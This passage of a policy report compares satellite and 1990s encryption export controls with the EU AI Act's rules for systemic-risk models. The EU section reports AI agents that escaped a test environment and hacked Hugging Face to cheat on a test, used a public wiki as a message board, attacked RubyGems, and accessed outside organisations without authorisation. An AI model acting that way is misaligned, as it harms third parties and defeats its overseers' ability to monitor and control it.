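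The Spacebus affair also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Hoffner draws. Europe found it harder to do without American parts than it advertised, and American suppliers kept some business that the surveys suggest they lost. But customers who believed the label still chose the satellite partly because of it, so their wish to avoid American controls was real. The affair is also awkward for defenders of the rules, because much of the appeal of these satellites was that China could launch them, so unlicensed American parts presumably ended up on Chinese rockets.

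The surveys need similar caution. The law required companies to answer, which reduces the risk that only angry ones replied. But they could give estimates, and they knew that large losses would strengthen the case for reform. Two American bidders that lost the same contract could each report its full value. The 2014 survey asked respondents to choose from eight harmful effects of export controls and offered no beneficial ones. The agency that ran it also stood to take over the licensing of most satellites if the reform went ahead. But the 2007 estimate left out sales that companies never tried to make, such as those of the magnets.

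Taken at face value, the $2.35 billion was about 17 percent of the companies' foreign sales but only about 1 percent of their total revenue. Employment in the surveyed companies grew by 22 percent over the same four years, and none reported layoffs because of export controls. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that satellite manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. That is more than three times the annual loss that companies reported to the government.

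The evidence of harm is strongest for exporters of parts, especially small ones. They paid more to comply, and foreign manufacturers could replace a single component much more easily than a whole satellite. In one example from the 2007 study, the makers of a European star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, redesigned it with French components to avoid ITAR. Such losses barely affect the market share of companies that sell finished satellites, so Hoffner's figures do not rule them out.

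### The 2014 reform

In their 2012 assessment, the Departments of Defense and State asked Congress to let the president return export control of ordinary satellites to the Commerce Department. They reported that in 2011 the Pentagon had reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and 4 percent with conditions. It refused the remaining 0.3 percent, about six applications, or returned them to the applicant for lack of information.

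Congress agreed in early 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014. Most communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to Commerce's list. Exporters could send many of these to the 36 countries without an individual licence, although a buyer there still needed permission to pass them on to a country outside the group. Military satellites, high-performance imaging satellites and sixteen especially sensitive technologies stayed under ITAR.

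Officials also replaced vague categories with measurable ones where they could. One test for imaging satellites in the draft rules was whether the aperture was wider than 0.35 metres. If the performance level that worried the Pentagon was secret, the drafters were to publish a threshold somewhat below it, so that exporters could tell whether the rule applied to them without learning the secret level. De Mooy's proposal to publish the trigger for AI reviews but keep the tests classified follows much the same logic.

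The reform changed almost nothing for exports to China. The law that allowed it also required officials to refuse satellite exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The 25 percent allowance does not apply to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A European satellite with one American connector designed for satellites still needs an American licence for export to China, which officials will almost certainly refuse.

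The departments had reasons to be strict. China's civilian and military space industries were closely connected, and American authorities had identified at least 26 major cases since 2006 involving Chinese acquisition of controlled technology. China had also recently tried to buy a complete set of European imaging satellites, but American re-export rules stopped the sale because the satellites contained American technology. This is the clearest success for the controls in this case, and it depended on applying them to foreign products with American parts. Yet China made great progress in space under these restrictions, and in 2010 it launched 15 rockets to the United States' 14. It might have advanced faster with American parts, but the controls did not stop its progress.

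### Narrowing a control by destination

The licensing figures for 2011 suggest that easing controls on allies gave up little security. Officials processed more than 300 applications for each one they refused or returned. The refusal rate somewhat understates the value of the old system, since the need for a licence may have discouraged questionable buyers from asking, and the government learned from applications where parts were going. The reform kept some of that information by requiring permission before goods left the group of allies.

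The 2014 reform made American parts easier to buy for European manufacturers that never planned to deal with China. Manufacturers that wanted Chinese customers or cheap Chinese launches still had the same reason to avoid American parts, because the ban on China remained. Hoffner thinks that most buyers of ITAR-free satellites were in this second group, and that the reform therefore made little difference to them.

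If Lutnick's letter of June 2026 had been as narrow as the satellite rules became, Anthropic's customers in Canada and Britain could have kept using Fable, and allied governments would have had less reason to call for AI of their own. But it would have been harder to enforce than the satellite rules. A satellite is a large object with a known buyer and a launch date, whereas someone in China can reach an AI model through an account or a server in an allied country. The government would also have to decide how far the ban applies to other companies' products that use the model. If it applied the rule for satellite connectors, a French software company that used an American model for just one minor feature would need US government permission to sell its product in China, and would have good reason to choose a different model.

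## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s the State Department controlled encryption software under ITAR, the arms export rules that also covered satellites, although anyone could copy the software onto a floppy disk. Of the older cases, encryption is in some ways the closest to AI, because the controlled item was a file that private companies wanted to sell worldwide. By 2000 the government had replaced most individual licences with a single technical review of each product.

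### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A key of *n* bits therefore has 2^*n* possible values, and each added bit doubles the number. An attacker who knows the scrambling method but not the key can try every value in turn. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, the length in the American government's standard of 1977, has

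2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

times as many.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to *Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption policy. That computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, but an intelligence agency can buy thousands of faster machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that 56-bit encryption had also been broken by 1997.

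Until the end of 1996, the State Department generally let companies export ordinary commercial software only if its encryption keys had no more than 40 bits. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could often get stronger encryption. The National Research Council's committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

### Weaker products at home

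American law never limited the encryption people could use inside the United States. But American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and many did not want to maintain a strong version of a product for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting both accounted for most of the expense.

Netscape offered two versions of its web browser. Americans could buy a boxed copy with strong encryption or download a weaker copy that met the export rules, and far more used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a single version of its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide, with 40-bit encryption. American users could replace the encryption module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not.

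The rules also weakened software they were not supposed to restrict. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of computer users, could also encrypt messages. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed it removed all its encryption code, including the code it needed to check identities.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Clinton administration used export rules partly to influence which encryption products Americans could buy, in part because officials doubted that they could get direct limits on domestic use. In the Fable case, Americans lost access because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from foreigners. Encryption companies in the 1990s could serve the two groups separately, but often found it too expensive.

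### Why the security agencies wanted controls

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption so that American agencies could keep reading the foreign communications they intercepted. Intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose some of this ability whatever the rules were, so the controls could only slow the loss. The other was to monitor and influence commercial products. A company that wanted to export had to show the government how its encryption worked, and officials could press for changes.

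Critics replied that strong encryption was already available abroad. The security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. However, the committee found that very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software, and that many of the separate encryption products had serious flaws. One British product accepted only letters and digits in its keys and ignored case, so a six-character key had about 2.2 billion (36^6) possible values, roughly 500 times fewer than a 40-bit key. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average.

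In 1993 the government began a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, who had written the free email encryption program PGP, after someone else posted it on the internet. It closed the case in 1996 without charges. The best argument for the controls depended on the difference between availability and widespread use. The committee explained that two copies of a good program abroad would not plausibly threaten national security, but 20 million might. A determined spy could always find strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their software. Officials also pointed out that criminals had kept using telephones for decades even though the police could tap them.

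This argument seems sound, but it justifies only part of what the government wanted. Major powers designed their own encryption, so American export rules could not stop them from using it. Encryption was not yet common in the United States either, so its low use abroad was not good evidence that the controls were working. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to some extent, but it could not separate their effect from a general lack of interest in security.

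### Lost sales and exposed users

Estimates of the cost to American business varied widely, and most came from groups that wanted the controls relaxed. These included three groups that represented technology companies, the Software Publishers Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project. Another was the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group that joined privacy organisations in a court brief in the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged the rules.

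| Who gave the estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Yearly revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue at risk in 2000 from encryption products | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue at risk in 2000 from related computer systems | $30–60 billion |
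| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Loss to the American economy by 2002 | $35–96 billion |

The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. One difficulty was deciding how much of a lost sale to attribute to encryption. Companies bought Lotus Notes, for example, to help their employees work together, but the product would not have been viable without encryption. If a foreign customer rejected it because the export version was too weak, the loss could be counted as the price of the whole product or only the value of a minor feature. The council still thought the controls affected a market of at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and expected it to grow.

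The larger figures in the table are forecasts or estimates of revenue at risk, not measurements of lost sales. Later sales are not a direct test of the two long-range forecasts, which were based on the controls continuing. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, two years before the end of the period covered by the Economic Strategy Institute. American software companies kept their strong position afterward, but this does not show that the forecasts were wrong, since the reform may have prevented some of the losses.

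Individual cases are more convincing. An American bank wanted to use encryption at a branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company won the contract. Intruders broke into another multinational company's office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site. The controls had left an American company's partner more exposed to spying, which security agencies are supposed to prevent.

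Official statistics made the licensing system look quicker and more generous than it was. The NSA usually decided within a few weeks of receiving a formal application, and officials said they approved nearly all of them. But companies often negotiated for much longer before they applied, and did not apply at all if officials had told them informally that a product would be refused. The low refusal rate for satellite exports may also have left out such cases. Some companies would speak to the committee only in confidence, because they feared that criticizing the system publicly would hurt their next application.

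### Bernstein and the publication of code

The controls also covered research. University teachers could not be sure whether they needed a licence to teach cryptography to foreign graduate students, or even to discuss it with a foreigner in the room. The National Research Council found that the government rarely enforced these rules, but researchers could still break them without knowing it.

Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it, along with the source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department decided that the paper did not need a licence.

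Bernstein's motive for writing Snuffle was partly political. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle to show how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. The code took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

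District judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas precisely. It held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that the government was stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

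The majority's reasoning depended heavily on how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered almost no limit. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. A researcher who was refused a licence could not ask a court to review the decision.

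The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, argued that source code is mainly a tool, since most people who download encryption code want to protect their messages and have no interest in what the code might express. He also noted that the government allowed researchers to publish the same code in print. He thought that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own research, but that this did not justify striking down the rules for everyone.

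In September 1999 the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then issued looser rules, and the case went back to Judge Patel. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could put his code on his website, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. He continued the case because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. In a 2002 announcement posted to the Politech mailing list, he complained that cryptographers had to send encryption software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners.

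At a hearing that October, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce this against researchers working together at conferences. Judge Patel dismissed the case in 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she found Bernstein had no standing to sue. Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) explains that she relied on the government's promises and did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

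Bernstein is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Another federal appeals court, in the case of the law professor Peter Junger, did hold in April 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but added that national security might still justify some regulation. Neither ruling clearly protects someone who publishes the weights of an AI model. Programmers can read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The Bernstein panel expressly left open whether its reasoning covered code that only computers can use. A paper on how to train a model, or the training code itself, would have a better claim to protection.

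### From individual licences to one review

Since the early 1990s, the government had required only one review for each of some products with weak encryption. If a program used 40-bit keys and met certain technical conditions, the State Department passed it to the Commerce Department, and the company could then sell it abroad without seeking approval for each customer. The reforms gradually extended this treatment to stronger encryption.

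| Period or date | Longest key for most commercial exports after one review | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 40 bits | Approved encryption methods |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | A promise to build key recovery within two years |
| Late 1998 | 56 bits | None on key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length | Reports on many exports afterwards |

In the first of these reforms, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This changed less at first than it seemed to, because his administration used the new rules to promote key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain with legal authority. Companies could export encryption of any strength if it included this feature. Stender (1998), in *Too Many Secrets*, defended the controls from the viewpoint of a former Navy signals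 intelligence analyst, but thought a scheme like this was a workable compromise.

Customers had little reason to want products with key recovery. A foreign bank could buy from a company whose government did not ask for the keys, and a group of cryptographers warned that the spare keys would give attackers a new way in. The administration dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products in 1998, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later abolished an exception for key recovery products because it had become obsolete.

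The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) completed most of the change. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in every country except seven that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence for more specialised ones. Programmers could publish source code freely if they charged no royalty for its use. The administration also announced that foreigners working in the United States would no longer need an export licence to work on encryption for American companies. Anthropic's foreign engineers had no such exemption for Fable in June 2026.

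Under the new system, officials still saw how a product worked before it went abroad and learned afterwards where much of it had gone. But a company with 500 private customers needed only one review, and after that could promise a delivery date. In October 2000 the government also removed a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

A single review would be harder to apply to AI. A company knows its product's key length before it applies, and that length does not change after the sale. Officials can discover a model's hacking ability only by testing it, and the result may change when the developer updates the model or a user connects it to new tools. If every update needed a new review, the process might never end. Officials could avoid this by reviewing only updates that raised a model's score on an agreed test by a set amount, but they would have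 to publish enough about the test for developers to know when to apply.

### Weak ciphers after the reform

The weakened encryption that companies had built into their products remained there after the reform. Browsers and web servers supported it for many years so that they could still communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an attacker on the network could trick some modern browsers and servers into using export-strength keys and then break them. The attacks put Americans as well as foreigners at risk, long after the rules had stopped serving any security purpose.

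The damage from this is hard to measure, since victims may never learn that someone has read their messages. But estimates of what the controls cost in the 1990s could not have included it. The damage also came from one particular kind of control, which made companies sell a deliberately weaker product. A rule that delayed a strong product or barred its sale to certain countries would not have left the same flaw.

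### What the security agencies lost

The reform took away most of the agencies' power to delay strong encryption. They kept much of their ability to monitor commercial products, because companies still had to submit them for review. Officials had expected to lose some access to foreign communications even without the reform, so it is responsible only for the access they lost sooner because of it. Measuring that loss would require secret records of which messages the NSA could no longer read, and an estimate of how soon foreign companies would have supplied strong encryption if the controls had stayed in place.

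Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in 1998 that widespread strong encryption without key recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism", according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* (1998). Like the industry's figures, this forecast came from an interested party and deserves caution. Officials cited Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, as dangerous people who had used encryption. But the authorities arrested both men before the 1996 reform, so the two had obtained encryption while the strict controls were still in force.

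By 1999 the controls were probably delaying the spread of strong encryption less than they had a few years earlier. Researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 foreign encryption products that year, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In October 2000 the American government chose a method designed by two Belgians as its new encryption standard. The agencies could still slow American companies, but much of the knowledge they wanted to contain already existed abroad.

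## The European Union's rules for AI models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires even less before a sale than the single review that replaced most American encryption licences. A developer tells the European Commission that it has, or will soon have, a very capable model, then does its own testing and releases the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission can later request information, impose fines and, in extreme cases, take the model off the European market.

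Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The evidence on costs therefore covers about sixteen months of compliance and only four months of enforcement.

### Which models count

A general-purpose model falls under these rules if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about two weeks.

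The Commission can also designate a model that does not meet the compute test. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the model's reach. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the law presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. Ordinary business use can therefore count towards a designation, but the Commission still has to weigh it with the other criteria and make a formal decision.

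A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before they begin the large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before it exists.

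When notifying the Commission, a developer may argue that its model is an exception, for example by showing that an inefficient training run used a great deal of compute but produced a model far behind the frontier. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer has to prove this, and the model stays under the rules if the Commission is unconvinced. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Six months is a long wait in AI, but the American pathogen rules offer no comparable route out of their strictest tier.

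Most businesses that adapt a model are not subject to the rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest testing whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A bank that trains a model further on its own documents will normally use a tiny fraction of that amount.

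### What developers must do

The Act's four main duties are to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The tests must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model cause harm. The systemic risks include those from a model's development, sale and use. Incident reports must go without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

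The voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to comply with these very general instructions. A company that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signatories must assess four specified risks, which range from weapons of mass destruction to large-scale manipulation. As CSET explains, they also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

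A developer might decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk if it gives a beginner substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The developer would test the model against that standard, add safeguards if it fails, and retest it until the remaining risk is acceptable. It would then describe the results in a report on the model for the AI Office.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the code improves on the safety policies and test results that most leading developers already published. One reason it gives is that developers have to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to mislead its testers, as well as its abilities.

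The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk. The cost of compliance may therefore rise as testing methods improve, even if the law does not change.

The code also defines "undue delay" in days. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

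### Sale without a permit

Developers must evaluate a model before first releasing it, but they may use their own staff, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes. They must also meet the two-week deadline for notification, but they do not have to wait for the Commission to consider the model. A developer that finds the risks acceptable can start selling the model the day after it finishes testing. It may delay the release because of its results, and the code requires it to do so if the risk is too high.

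The Commission's powers are much stronger after that. It can demand documents, and if these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* allows it to request source code as well as ordinary access. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

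The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, officials can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this makes the harsher remedy easier to use than the milder one. EU law generally requires officials to act proportionately, so a court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, but no court has yet considered the question.

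If the Commission forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, it could hurt customers as badly as the American export order did in June 2026. A French software company would lose the model just as suddenly, on the day the decision took effect.

The difference is mainly in what happens before that day. AI Office staff may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can close the case by making the developer's own promises binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, including reasons for the decision and normally at least ten working days to respond. Officials can skip the hearing in an emergency, so a Friday-evening order is still possible, but it would apply only to the European market and the developer could challenge it in court.

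### The research exclusion and escaped agents

The Act excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, and the ordinary duties apply once a research project becomes a product.

A university group can therefore train an experimental model and publish its findings without going through the systemic-risk process. This protection is much broader than what American cryptographers had in the 1990s.

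The exclusion became controversial in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models were working as agents, carrying out a series of steps on their own. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in order to cheat on the test.

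If the law exempts testing, it might also exempt this incident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. It is unclear whether the exception for real-world testing covers this case, because the Act defines such testing as a planned activity to gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test a model on Hugging Face.

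The European Commission says that a developer's duties run from the start of pre-training until the model's retirement. The AI Act partly supports this reading, because its duty to reduce systemic risks expressly covers risks from development. The Commission's FAQ also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service that the company sells.

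The Commission's view seems persuasive for models that a company already sells or is preparing to sell. Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face case, was on sale by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Commission's view is harder to defend for a model that a company never releases and uses only in experiments. Such a model can do just as much damage if it escapes, so the exclusion that protects research also leaves a gap in the law.

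### The national security exclusion

Governments insisted on another exclusion, for AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states keep control of their national security, so France, for example, could impose its own secrecy or access rules on a military AI system even if the Commission disagreed.

The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a company sells the same product to an army and to insurers, the Act covers it, although the army's own use stays exempt. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, not to models. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a targeting program. A defence contract therefore doesn't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties if it offers a general-purpose model to the public.

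The boundary is less clear for police forces and for companies that protect power grids, because public security comes under the Act and national security does not. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog, the two are hard to separate, and a future court ruling could narrow the national security exclusion to fit earlier EU case law. Until then, a company that sells to both an intelligence service and the police may have to comply with the Act to be safe.

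### Four months of enforcement

The unit that exercises the new powers had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the first choice and formal powers, such as fines, as a fallback. Most of the relevant developers had signed the code and had been holding such discussions for a year.

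On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Drawing on experience representing AI developers, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

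More than 30 companies got letters, nearly one for each member of the unit. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the first weeks, reports that most of the letters went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.

The incidents soon made the Commission's tone harsher. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Four days later, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public software library. According to Soares, the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not filed the required report on that attack. A Commission spokesman told developers to get their house in order and said that officials could recall models in extreme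 cases.

By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that these were the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November officials also asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

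By late November the Commission had announced no fine or restriction on any model. European customers kept their access throughout, unlike in the case of Fable. In an open letter, three European non-profits and a group of politicians and researchers complained that sending letters was not enough. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' reports about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

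The RubyGems case supports them. A duty to report incidents is of little use if officials learn about one from outside researchers four months later. In the similar Hugging Face case, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The lack of disruption is therefore only partly a success of the law's design, because officials have also barely used their stronger powers.

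### Complaints about other rules

The AI Act contains several sets of rules, and most of them apply to far more companies than the systemic-risk duties do. People often blame the Act as a whole for costs unrelated to systemic risk.

| Rules | Who has to comply | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Anyone who sells or uses such AI | Mostly since February 2025 |
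| Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | All developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025 |
| Systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable models | Since August 2025 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Companies that sell or use them | Since August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit | Companies that sell or use such systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

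The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are the rules most likely to affect an ordinary bank or hospital. It did so in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, after companies and other groups reported problems in 2025. It did not postpone the systemic-risk duties, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

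Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation. xAI had no obvious reason to please the Commission, so its choice suggests that at least one frontier developer found the systemic-risk duties easier to accept than the copyright rules.

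### What the duties have cost so far

Few companies bear the direct cost of these rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. The number of such companies has probably grown, but it is still tiny compared with the number of European firms that use AI.

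Nobody seems to have measured what compliance costs these developers. The most widely quoted figure, €31 billion over five years, comes from a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation. The estimate concerned the proposed rules for high-risk uses and does not include the systemic-risk duties, which lawmakers had not yet written.

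The cost of compliance probably depends heavily on a company's size, because much of the work is the same for everyone. If testers, security engineers and lawyers cost a developer an extra €10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but equal to a fifth of the training budget for a new company that spends €50 million to train its first large model. Large American developers already did much of this work before the law required it, so their additional cost is smaller still, and the burden may fall mainly on European companies trying to catch up.

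Delayed launches are easier to find, but the best-known ones had other causes. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised questions. Apple held back several AI features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Both delays happened before the systemic-risk duties began to apply in August 2025, and no comparable delay has clearly resulted from those duties since. The US government caused the best-documented interruption for European customers in 2026.

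Companies may delay a model's European launch without explaining why, so this absence of evidence is not conclusive. A useful test would compare the gap between American and European release dates before and after August 2025, for models above and below the threshold. If the gap grew only for models above the threshold, the systemic-risk duties would be the most likely cause.

The risk that the Commission will use its powers also creates work for customers. Cornelißen advises German software teams to include the loss of a model in the EU among their project risks and to design products so that they can easily switch models. This takes engineering time even if the Commission never withdraws a model. But the same precautions would have helped with the American order in June, and a careful team would take them anyway in case a supplier failed or raised its prices.

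European researchers have lost access to some open-weight models because Meta's licences for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that can process images did not grant rights to people living in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main dispute at the time was over the use of Europeans' posts as training data. Meta issued both licences before the AI Act's systemic-risk duties applied. The Act may still have contributed, since companies prepare for laws in advance, but data-protection law is the more likely explanation.

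The duties could also help outside researchers. The AI Office has asked developers how they allow independent testing, and if it pushes them to open their models to more testers, academics may get access they would not otherwise have had. American security officials did the opposite in June, when cyber researchers lost all access to Fable. It is not yet known whether European academics have gained any such access.

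### Whether regulation explains Europe's weaker AI industry

Europe has far fewer leading AI companies than the United States, and critics often blame regulation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that other differences matter more. European companies face a market still divided by language and national law, and they raise money in shallower capital markets. Bankruptcy is harsher on founders, and Europe is worse at attracting talented people from abroad.

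The history supports her view, since American companies dominated search engines, social networks and cloud computing before the EU passed its strictest digital laws. The systemic-risk duties are an even weaker explanation for the gap, because they began in August 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already far ahead of any European rival.

A good reply is that regulation can make an existing weakness worse. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found in 2022 that the EU's data-protection law led to the disappearance of about a third of the apps in Google's store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, and some may have abused people's data. But such a large fall in new products is hard to reconcile with the view that digital rules have little effect on innovation. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness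 blamed fragmented markets and a lack of finance, much as Bradford does, but also criticised the number and complexity of EU technology rules.

However, the app study mainly shows what happens when a law covers hundreds of thousands of small developers. A rule that covers a few very large ones would not have the same effect unless they passed the cost on or withdrew their products.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further than Bradford and rejects the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win a technological race. He argues that a lead gained by deregulation does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a government that deregulated would accept lasting dangers for a few months' advantage.

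Abiri's argument that speed gives a country no lasting lead is a good one about national strategy, but it is less reassuring for a company, which can still lose money by going slowly. As Dean Ball argued about American pre-release review, a delay of a few weeks costs a developer more when rivals catch up faster.

He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that regulated markets attract money. He draws support partly from environmental law, where a well-known theory holds that strict standards can lead firms to innovate enough to recover some or all of the cost of complying. A later review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

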